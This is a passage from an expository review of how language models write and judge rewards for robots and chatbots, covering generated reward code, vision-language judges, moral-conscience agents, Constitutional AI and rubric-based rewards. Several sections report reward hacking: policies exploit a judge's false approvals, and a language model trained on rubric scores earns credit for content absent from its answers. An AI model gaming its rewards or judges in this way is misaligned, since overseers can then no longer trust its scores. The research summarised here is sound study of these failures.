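| Rescue World: avoid danger zones while carrying | 0 | 62.5 | 76.9 |
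| iTHOR: alternate types | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |
| iTHOR: avoid the stool when handling an egg | 0 | 0 | 75.0 |
| Kitchen: chop in the preferred order | 0 | 10.0 | 92.9 |

In Rescue World, the flat rewards did no better on the order of deliveries than training with no preference, which got the order right by chance in one run in five. Both methods did fairly well on danger zones because the state records whether the robot is carrying something, which is all the information a flat reward needs.

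The percentages are lower once the discarded candidates are counted. With 24 candidates, 76.9 per cent can only mean 10 out of 13, and 92.9 per cent 13 out of 14. So about 42 per cent of all the two-level candidates in Rescue World, and 54 per cent in Kitchen, led to expert-level ordering. A designer can automatically discard policies that fail the task, but she has to look at the behaviour of the rest to find the bad ones.

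The Kitchen result also shows that a preference can be expressible as a reward but still hard to write down. A flat reward written by the researchers produced the right chopping order in every run, but only one of GPT-4o's flat rewards did. To write a correct one, GPT-4o had to use map coordinates to identify which ingredient the robot was chopping, while the two-level reward could refer to the subtask "chop onion".

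### Errors in generated programs

One flat reward for Rescue World depends on which type of supply the robot delivered last. GPT-4o created a variable for this, set it to −1 and added a comment that the value should be "inferred from context". The program never changes the variable, and no supply has the code −1, so the robot never receives the bonus for fetching the same type again. The program still runs without errors and appears to encode the preference.

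A flat reward for iTHOR treats the last object as an apple if there is any apple in the sink. It then gives a bonus of 5 whenever the robot tries to pick up or put down anything while objects of the other type remain on the table. As printed, the code gives this bonus even if the attempt fails. Two useless attempts to pick something up would therefore earn 10, the same as delivering an object. This is the same kind of mistake as rewarding a cyclist for every movement towards the goal.

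Flat rewards made some behaviour worse than using no preference reward. In iTHOR, policies trained with them averaged −35.2 for avoiding the stool, compared with −23.4 for policies trained only on the task. Qian and colleagues found that although the prompt asked the robot to keep its distance on the way to an egg, the programs penalised it only when it picked up or put down an object.

### Ratings from 30 people

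Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people online to watch videos of the agents and rate from 1 to 5 how well they followed the written preferences. They kept the answers of the 30 who passed the attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Participants didn't know which method had produced each video, and every video showed a policy that completed the task.

| Rating | Flat rewards | Two-level rewards |
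|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The two methods received similar safety ratings in Rescue World. Sixty-two per cent of the policies trained on two-level rewards received a perfect safety score from every participant, compared with 50 per cent of those trained on flat rewards.

The ratings support the claim that viewers can see the difference in ordering. But participants checked explicit rules, such as whether the robot entered a yellow square while carrying food, and nobody asked them whether it moved naturally or considerately. For the two-level method, a person had also already divided the task into subtasks and separated the preferences about order from those about execution, while the flat prompt contained neither division. The results therefore show the value of both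 supplying this structure and the language model's ability to use it.

### Comparing the search methods

Later systems refined Eureka's loop in many ways, but their developers tested them with different models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of them on a common set of simulated robotics tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Most searches trained 40 policies each. REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards in parallel instead of keeping only the best one, did best on every set of tasks except the humanoid ones. None of the other five consistently outperformed another.

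The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in three of the systems. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the saved version of the policy that had earned the most of that reward, rather than by the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- scoring candidates by whether the policy completed the task;
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

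Adding tips on reward design, the environment's full source code or a written explanation of each design had no clear benefit. The experiment used nine tasks with five runs of each, so it could have missed small effects, but it gives little support to the more elaborate additions. After trying 24 combinations, the researchers found a search method, built mostly from simple choices, that ranked above all six published systems.

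Further rounds of revision mostly adjust the weights. To measure how much the rewards change, the researchers used a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 for two rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the first generated rewards were already fairly close to the benchmark's hidden reward, at about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the hidden one didn't lead to better scores. The search can therefore improve a policy without getting closer to the human-written reward.

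These searches also produced the unnatural humanoid gaits and the arm that pressed too hard on a patient. The arm's scratching policy scored well on the benchmark's task reward but poorly on its separate reward for patients' preferences. The search hadn't used that second reward, so it did not favor gentler policies.

The human study covered 257 video clips, but only 24 have completion scores from both raters and only 17 have naturalness scores from both, so the correlations between the raters' scores are rough. The raters gave a low naturalness score to 11 of 75 clips that they judged largely or fully complete. These samples are too small to estimate how often generated rewards produce strange behaviour.

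### Checking a reward before relying on it

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, so some systems try to reject bad candidates earlier. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a check of whether each candidate gave an expert's behaviour a higher return than random behaviour. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates while the paper's search method was being developed, and it was removed. A reward can easily pass such a test and still fail to teach the task or rank two competent policies correctly.

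Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, treat each generated reward as a hypothesis and test it on the policy that is currently being trained. They pause training at time *t* and make a copy of the learner, *z_t*, for each candidate reward *h*. Each copy trains on its own reward for a short period *L*, and the researchers then score all the copies on the same measure of success:

$$J_t(h) = \text{Eval}\big(\text{Train}(z_t, h, L)\big)$$

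Each test starts from an identical copy, so differences in earlier experience don't affect the comparison. The computation required grows with the number of pauses, the number of candidate rewards and the length of each test, so the method suits a handful of candidates.

Which reward tests best depends on how good the policy already is. A simulated robot arm that can't yet reach a cabinet gets no useful signal from a reward for opening it, so a reward for partial progress may do best in early tests. Once the arm is more competent, a reward closer to the real task can do better. In the experiments, the early rankings were unstable, and a clear later winner appeared only after the policy had improved. The method switches rewards partway through training if the rankings settle on a new winner, and keeps the current reward if they stay ambiguous.

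The main test used three rewards the researchers had structured by hand, with eight runs per method. The scores measure success at opening the cabinet.

| Training | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, plus extra training equal to the cost of the checks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the early reward, then the later one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
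| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training could account for much of the gain in the highest score, but it didn't help the policy keep its ability until the end. The timing of the switch also mattered, since doubling the warm-up removed most of that gain.

The evidence is less settled for rewards written by a language model. The short warm-up raised the highest score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. When Wu and colleagues chose a schedule on some runs and tested it on five others, the first set reached 0.800. For the second set, they report 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another. Every method got the maximum score on an easier balancing task, and no method learned anything useful on a block-stacking task. The experiments are a good reason not to reject a reward after one early test, but they don't establish a schedule that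 works in general.

### What the designer still supplies

A language model can draft dozens of rewards in the time a person needs to write one, and it can suggest features the designer might forget. For a robot that has to carry a glass carefully, it might add terms for tilting the glass, spilling the water and passing close to people, when the designer had thought only of breakage. But the simulator's code doesn't specify how long the owner would wait to avoid a spill, so the language model has to guess the weight on spilling, and the search then adjusts that weight to suit the fitness function.

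The preferences in these experiments were also much more precise than "be careful". Qian and colleagues told GPT-4o to penalise the robot for being within 1.5 metres of the stool, but only on trips that involved an egg. For the alternating rule, they found that the behaviour was very sensitive to the size of the reward, so they added advice on how large the bonus should be relative to the other terms. A person had therefore chosen the feature, the threshold, the exceptions and part of the weighting before the language model wrote any code.

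Mistakes can also come from the task description or the evidence. In the October 2026 comparison, people found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and some camera angles hid the outcomes a model was supposed to score, problems that a better reward program could not have corrected.

REvolve's developers were interested in tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure, so they originally had people compare videos of trained policies and used the resulting ratings as the fitness score. The version in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the benchmark's score instead, which takes much less human effort. Having people compare every pair of eight policies would take 28 judgments a round, or 140 over five rounds.

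## Language models that judge an agent's behaviour

A language model can judge an agent's behaviour when no formula measures good behaviour and people can't review every episode. The designer describes the behaviour she wants, the model receives a written record or pictures of what the agent did, and its judgement becomes the reward. The description can include words such as "stubborn" or "considerate", which no sensor measures. For this to work, the model's judgements have to match what people mean by those words, and keep matching as the agent trains to get favourable judgements.

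### From a yes or no to a reward

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as the judge. The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's account of what she wants, a written record of the episode, and a question asking whether the record fits her account. A short program reads the answer and gives the agent a reward of 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No". If it finds neither, it skips the episode.

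The hardest of the three tasks was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which the agent, Alice, bargained with a fixed partner, Bob. The researchers trained her in four styles. A versatile Alice never repeats a proposal, a stubborn one keeps repeating the same proposal, a competitive one gets more points than Bob, and a push-over gets fewer. The researchers used these definitions only to check the results. GPT-3 received the name of the style and three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation.

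The other tasks were simpler. In the ultimatum game, the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, and one user might want it to refuse anything below 30 per cent. In the matrix games, two players each choose an action, and the user wants, for example, equal payoffs or the highest total payoff. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of the rewards and of the trained agents.

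| Task | Rewards: baseline | Rewards: GPT-3 | Agent: baseline | Agent: GPT-3 | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 67 | 91 | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Matrix games | 19 | 61 | 54 | 88 | 100 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 90 | 33 | 80 | 84 |

In the matrix games, the baseline is GPT-3 without the user's objective. Agents in these games were more accurate than the rewards they were trained on, because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome. In the other two tasks, the baseline is a small neural network trained on the same few examples. That network would have needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3, so the language model's main benefit is that it needs fewer labelled examples.

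Much of the meaning came from the explanations. When the researchers replaced "stubborn" with synonyms such as "obstinate", the accuracy of the rewards fell from 97 to 91 per cent. When they changed or removed the explanations, it fell to 79 per cent.

The researchers also asked ten people to choose a style or invent their own, such as "polite" or "considerate", and to label three negotiations. The resulting agents scored 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the opposite labels. This is promising for words that nobody has defined, but distinguishing a considerate negotiator from an inconsiderate one is an easy test. A yes-or-no reward also gives an agent no credit for becoming slightly more considerate. In the two simpler tasks, the researchers collected GPT-3's answers in advance and reused them, so the agents had little chance to discover unusual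 behaviour that GPT-3 would misjudge.

### Comparing a picture with a sentence

Kwon and colleagues had to write a program that turned each episode into text. A robot with a camera can use pictures instead. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on captioned images. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and the other does the same for a sentence. Training makes the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. If **s** is the vector for the current picture and **g** the one for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

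$$R_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

This reward also depends on details unrelated to the task. Suppose each vector had only three numbers, measuring how strongly a picture or sentence conveys a humanoid robot, kneeling and an odd background. (Real vectors are much longer, and their entries have no such labels.) The task sentence has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). A picture of a robot standing against a plain background has (1, 0, 0), and one of a robot kneeling against an odd background has (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). Both pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to the sentence, so the kneeling robot gets no more reward than the standing one.

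To correct this, the designer adds a baseline sentence that describes the ordinary scene, such as "a humanoid robot". With all vectors scaled to length 1, the corrected reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}(\mathbf{s}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\rVert^2$$

where proj(**s**) is the nearest point to **s** on the line through the baseline and task sentences. Setting α to 0 gives the original similarity, and setting it to 1 ignores everything except the position along that line. If the baseline sentence is (1, 0, 0), the kneeling robot is 90 per cent of the way to the task sentence and earns 0.998, while the standing robot still earns 0.8. The line may also miss something that matters, so the researchers recommend a value of α between the two extremes.

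In their main experiment, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot with the uncorrected reward. A person watched 100 episodes for each task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot always succeeded at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of episodes, and it never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator, because the robot has round feet. A robot with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish these poses from standing.

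The method also depended on realistic pictures and a large model. Success at kneeling rose from 36 to 91 per cent when the researchers gave the robot and background more realistic colours, and to 100 per cent when they also moved the camera. With any of three smaller versions of CLIP, the success rate was zero. But agreement between CLIP's reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so a designer could not have used it to predict which model would be the first to work. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, likewise found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents.

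All eight tasks are poses that a single picture can show. Judging a preference about how the robot moves, such as kneeling gently rather than dropping to its knees, would need at least a video.

### Moral and social ratings in a gridworld

Common sense is a harder test because the right action depends on the situation, and the user may never mention it. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 to answer as a socially and morally aware person and rate events from −10 to 10. An agent on a small grid received these ratings as extra reward while it learned to fetch a key and reach a door, which earned 100 points.

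In one grid, a vase stood on the shortest path, and GPT-3.5 rated breaking it −3. An ordinary Q-learning agent hit the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent with the ratings never did. The ratings also made exploration safer, because the agent checked the neighbouring squares before moving. It had a 30 per cent chance of avoiding an event rated −3 and always avoided one rated −10.

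A second grid offered two routes, one that killed a person and one that broke ten vases. GPT-3.5 rated the killing −10 and each broken vase −3, so breaking all ten scored −30 and the reward favoured killing. Wang therefore also had GPT-3.5 compare whole episodes, and slightly raised the agent's estimates for the actions in the one it judged better. By the end of training, the agent no longer killed the person. Wang also writes that the agent broke all ten vases in almost every early episode, so it is unclear how much the comparisons changed its behaviour.

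They don't correct how harm is weighed against the task. If the agent could only have reached the door by killing the person, it would still have gained about 90 points by doing so, because Wang set the reward for the door at 100 and the largest penalty at 10.

In a third grid, the agent could take a shower, eat a hamburger or change its clothes on the way to the door. It ate the hamburger and avoided the other two activities when the prompt described a public place, but did all three when the prompt described a private one. The ratings therefore reflected the setting, but they also led the agent to do extra activities when its only task was to leave. It couldn't repeat an activity forever, because each item worked only once and every step slightly reduced its reward.

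Wang surveyed 15 people, whose average ratings mostly agreed with GPT-3.5's. They differed over eating in public, since some people imagined a restaurant and others a bus. The prompts stated the setting and the consequence, such as "breaking a vase". In a real house, the system would have to infer whether the vase might break and whether anyone would mind.

### A learned conscience in text games

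Text adventure games offer far more situations than a small grid. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) collected 25 of them, and annotators spent six months marking the morally important actions in the games' source code. The games award points for progress, however the player achieves it. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral by the annotators' standards.

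The agent chooses among typed commands with Q-learning. A separate language model, trained on everyday moral judgments, receives each command as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp." Its output *f(a)* is a score for how immoral the action is. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system lowers the agent's estimate for that command:

$$Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(a) > \tau\big]$$

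*c* is the situation, and the bracketed term is 1 when the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. γ is the size of the penalty, not the discount factor. The researchers set it to 10, which effectively bans the command. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after an immoral action, and they ran both versions with the annotators' labels in place of the learned judgments. Immorality in the table is the total severity of harmful acts in an episode, with each act scored from 1 to 3.

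| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned judgments, lower reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Learned judgments, banned commands | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotators' labels, lower reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Annotators' labels, banned commands | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Banning commands that the model judged immoral reduced immorality by 39 per cent overall, with reductions in 22 of the 25 games and almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent and 23 games, which don't match its tables.) Bans based on the annotators' labels removed nearly all the harm, so the main weakness was the model's judgments, which were only 63.4 per cent accurate on a hard test of everyday morality. The model also receives only the command, and "I press the button" doesn't indicate what the button does. Lowering the reward after a command can take its consequences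 into account. This did worse than the ban here, but the penalty was also a much weaker deterrent.

The agents completed less than 4 per cent of the games, which is too little to show that a conscience does not reduce performance. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality score of 14.12, so solving later puzzles may require some harmful actions.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 shows more of the trade-off. It has 134 text games with over 572,000 scenes and labels for acts such as deception, killing and seeking power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared several agents on ten of the games. One has a similar artificial conscience, which lowers its estimates for harmful actions during training. Their own method leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its choices with those of a classifier when it plays:

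$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

For example, if the agent assigns a 90 per cent probability to killing a guard and the classifier assigns 10 per cent, an equal mixture kills the guard half the time. In the table, random play is set to 100 for both kinds of harm. The figures for mixtures are averages over agents that each steer away from one type of harm.

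| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Equal mixture with a classifier | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier only | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

The conscience removed most of the extra harm and lowered the score by 7 per cent, though the agent still did slightly more harm than one choosing at random. The mixtures were much better at preventing a particular harm. An agent that followed only the killing classifier killed half as often as a random agent but scored no better. An equal mixture lost nearly half the points. The advantage of mixing is that a user can choose the type of harm and the strength of the correction without retraining the agent.

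### Facts the robot has to look for

A text game describes the relevant facts, but a robot may have to find them. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to tidy a desk with a Lego sports car on it. The robot should leave the car alone if it is a carefully built model on display, but put it away if it is a toddler's toy. Knowing this rule doesn't help if a bag hides most of the car.

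In their system, a language model receives a list of the objects on the desk and writes a question about each, such as whether the car is made of Lego. It then chooses the front, back, left, right or top view, and the robot takes a close-up from that side. A vision-language model answers the question from the photograph. After up to five rounds, the language model chooses one of five ways to deal with each object. The models choose actions directly, so the system uses no reward or training.

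The researchers tested the system on photographs of 308 objects from 70 untidy surfaces. It beat a version that asked no questions by an average of 27.7 per cent. It beat a version that asked questions but used only the original photograph by 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Close-ups let people answer many more of the questions, but raised the vision-language models' accuracy only from 48 to 53 per cent and from 52 to 56 per cent. These models therefore limited the system even when the robot had the right photograph. The system also relied on people to supply the objects' names.

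The five people who chose the correct answer for each object agreed on average only 67 per cent of the time, partly because they differed on what counts as dirty. People similarly disagreed about whether a robot's gait looked natural. A robot can't tell how clean an owner wants her mug just by looking, so it sometimes has to ask.

### "Drive safely" and "a collision"

A robot can photograph a Lego car, but "safely" doesn't correspond to any particular picture. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, argue that this makes "drive safely" a poor instruction for models that compare scenes with sentences. There are endless ways to drive safely, and they have no common appearance. A collision is easy to picture, so the researchers reward distance from it:

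$$r_t = 1 - \text{similarity}(o_t,\ \text{“a collision is happening”})$$

Here *o_t* is the scene at time *t*, given as a picture, a short video or a written description. The cars were trained in a motorway simulator and then tested in heavier traffic, with 17 drives at each traffic level. The table shows how many drives ended without a collision.

| Reward | Training traffic | Heavier | Heaviest |
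|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, unlike a collision | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Picture, like safe driving | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Video, unlike a collision | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Video, like safe driving | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Text, unlike a collision | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Text, like safe driving | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Same reward at every step | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Hand-written, for survival and speed | 16 | 15 | 10 |

Rewarding distance from a collision did at least as well as rewarding similarity to safe driving in every comparison. The "drives safely" reward usually did no better than a constant reward, which rewards a car only for continuing to drive, and it did much worse with pictures. This supports the claim that the models couldn't connect the phrase to what was on the road.

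The evidence that the models understood "collision" is weaker. A constant reward did almost as well as the collision rewards, except in the heaviest traffic, where the video version had five more successful drives. With so few drives, a difference of one or two means little. The formula may also explain part of the result. If similarities range from 0.2 to 0.3, the collision reward ranges from 0.7 to 0.8, so it mostly rewards the car for surviving, while the highest safe-driving reward is 50% above the lowest. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the advantage came from the words or from this difference in scale.

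The cars trained to avoid collisions also drove more slowly. In the training traffic, the picture version covered 694 units of distance, compared with 930 for the hand-written reward. Adding a hand-written speed term to the text version raised its distance from 682 to 926, with one collision in 17 drives.

The designers had also done much of the grounding themselves. For the text version, a program calculated the time to a possible collision and wrote it into the description, so the language model received both the word "collision" and that time. For pictures and videos, the designers replaced the simulator's rectangles with realistic cars and changed the sentence to "White car collides with a blue car."

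Avoiding collisions is only part of driving safely. Ye and colleagues suggest adding sentences about running a red light or blocking an emergency lane, but a designer who does this is again listing and weighing harms one by one.

### Mistakes that training can exploit

Even a fairly accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failures while the agent is still learning. Suppose a judge approves 90 per cent of successful attempts and 5 per cent of failed ones, and an untrained robot succeeds once in a hundred attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the judge approves 9 successes and about 50 failures, so about 85 per cent of the rewards reinforce the wrong behaviour. The robot can learn to cause these mistakes only if they follow a pattern rather than occurring at random. The simulated hand exploited such a pattern when it learned to hover between the camera and the object.

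In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model watched a simulated robot attempt a nut-assembly task and gave a reward of 1 when it judged the task complete. It often gave the reward too early. The policy trained on these rewards learned to exploit the false approvals and never solved the task.

Models made for robotics also make such mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed to estimate a robot's progress. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that should have put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. The first mistake rewards stopping early, and the second gives too little reward for a correct action. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model is wrong.

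The wording of the instruction can also affect the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) investigates vision-language models that give the same robot behaviour contradictory rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction. GPT-3 performed fairly well with synonyms for "stubborn", but it was also given three explained examples.

Like a learned reward model, a judge can be accurate on recorded videos and still fail once a robot trains on its scores. *CriticHack* (2026) therefore evaluates visual rewards while robot policies optimise them.

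## Written principles and rubrics as rewards for language models

Many preferences about a chatbot's behavior, such as "admit uncertainty" or "don't lecture the user", are easier to write down than to measure. A reward model can learn them from thousands of human comparisons, but nobody can read its weights to see what it learned. Developers therefore also write their values as text and have a language model judge the chatbot's responses against that text. These judgments become training data or a reward.

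### Constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic introduced an early version of this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaces human judgements about harm with a constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary language. The researchers wanted their chatbot to explain its objections to a harmful request instead of being evasive, and they wanted to be able to change the objective without collecting new human judgements.

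*Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a law paper, describes two stages of training, supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. In the first stage, a language model answers a harmful request, critiques its answer against a principle from the list, and revises it. After repeating this for many requests, the developers train the model to produce the revised answers directly.

In the second stage, the chatbot writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model judges which better fits a principle. These comparisons train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the chatbot. People still provide the comparisons for helpfulness.

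The chatbot therefore trains on a learned reward model, which it can exploit like any other. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that too much training produced boilerplate language and overly harsh responses. They also report that choosing a principle at random for each comparison made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. But a judge given only one principle at a time can't settle a conflict between two.

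### One principle or a list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether the list could be replaced by a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The largest models trained this way became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in specific motivations such as power. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper discussing the experiment, the model with the general principle detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms.

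A broad principle can work because a large language model's training data includes a great deal of text about what people consider good or bad for humanity. But that data also determines what the principle means to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this may favour views that are common in the data, and that developers may find the bias hard to detect before release. A general principle is therefore best suited to values that most writers share.

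### Rules as features of a reward

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses much more specific rules. The researchers started from the instructions a company would give human raters. Under a simplified instruction for requests that the chatbot should refuse, a refusal scores 7 points if the chatbot briefly apologizes and says it can't help. It loses a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and any refusal that contains forbidden content scores 1 point.

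The method breaks such instructions into propositions that a language model can check, such as "the response contains judgemental language". The result for each proposition becomes a feature φ_i, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i$$

where *R*_helpful comes from a reward model that considers only helpfulness. The researchers fit the weights so that the total reward ranks example responses in the order that the rules require.

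Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer that complies with a dangerous request, 0.5 to a polite refusal and 0.6 to a judgemental one. With weights of −3 for complying and −1 for judgemental language, the totals are −1.0, 0.5 and −0.4, so the polite refusal scores highest. If the weight for complying were only −1, the dangerous answer would score highest, with 1.0. This is the same weighted sum that designers use for robots, except that a language model measures the features.

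### Conflicts and gaps in written values

A longer document gives more guidance, but its principles have more chances to conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts in model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values, such as honesty and kindness, and compared the responses of twelve leading models.

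In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, their responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, wording that allowed several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. Models from different developers also consistently favoured different values. Developers can use disagreement to find passages that need clarification, but they will miss gaps that every model fills in the same mistaken way.

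Developers' current documents combine rules with judgement. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on judgement. It explains the reasons for its values and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to create biological weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec also has fixed prohibitions, alongside defaults that developers or users can change. Fixed rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to identify, but they can require the wrong action in situations their writers didn't foresee. Judgement can adapt to those situations but is harder to check.

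### From a rubric to a number

A constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric is usually specific to one. It lists criteria with weights, and a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. A desirable property has a positive weight and an undesirable one has a negative weight. If *g_k* is 1 when criterion *k* applies to the response and 0 when it doesn't, a common formula for the reward is

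$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. The rubric has three criteria, one of which deducts points for recommending aspirin, because doctors advise against giving it to babies.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
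| Asks how old the baby is | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | No | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Answer A earns 5 points for urgent care and 4 for not recommending aspirin, for a total of 9 out of 12. Answer B earns 5 + 3 = 8, so its dangerous recommendation of aspirin leaves it only one point behind A. The blank answer earns 4 points, a third of the maximum, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

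*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a version that subtracts points for undesirable properties and divides by the positive weights alone. The rewards become 0.63, 0.5 and 0. This rarely changes what the chatbot learns. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward or changing their scale makes no difference. But the second formula also raises negative totals to zero, so an answer that only recommends aspirin scores the same as a blank one.

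### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested what happens when a language model trains on such rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each set of prompts, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses on the same rubrics but were not used in training.

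At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three reference judges.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the reference majority before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
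| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the reference judges' scores levelled off. By the end, most of the new credit the model earned was for things that were not in its answers. The rise in this share is more informative than its starting level, because counting only new credits makes the judge's mistakes a larger part of the total. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine, although they wrote better answers overall.

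The pattern also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. This loss is 25 per cent of the gain according to the paper's text, but 19 per cent according to the scores in its table. The model with the strong judge finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

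The reference judges also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared these judges' verdicts with those of human experts on other responses, and the judges scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement. The strong training judge scored about the same, so it may have been correct in giving some of the credits that the reference judges rejected. The weak training judge scored about 75. Its false credits became more common during training, which a steady error in the reference judges wouldn't explain.

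### Three ways to misread a criterion

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that all three reference judges rejected. They had language models describe and sort the mistakes, which fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion from the medical rubrics illustrates all three groups. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

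In 36 per cent of cases, the judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, even though its instructions explicitly required all parts. For example, it might give credit to an answer that compares plasma with red cells but never mentions dilution.

In 35 per cent of cases, the judge treated a point as stated when the answer had left it out. For example, an answer might mention that anaemia is common in pregnancy without explaining the role of plasma, and the judge might infer that explanation.

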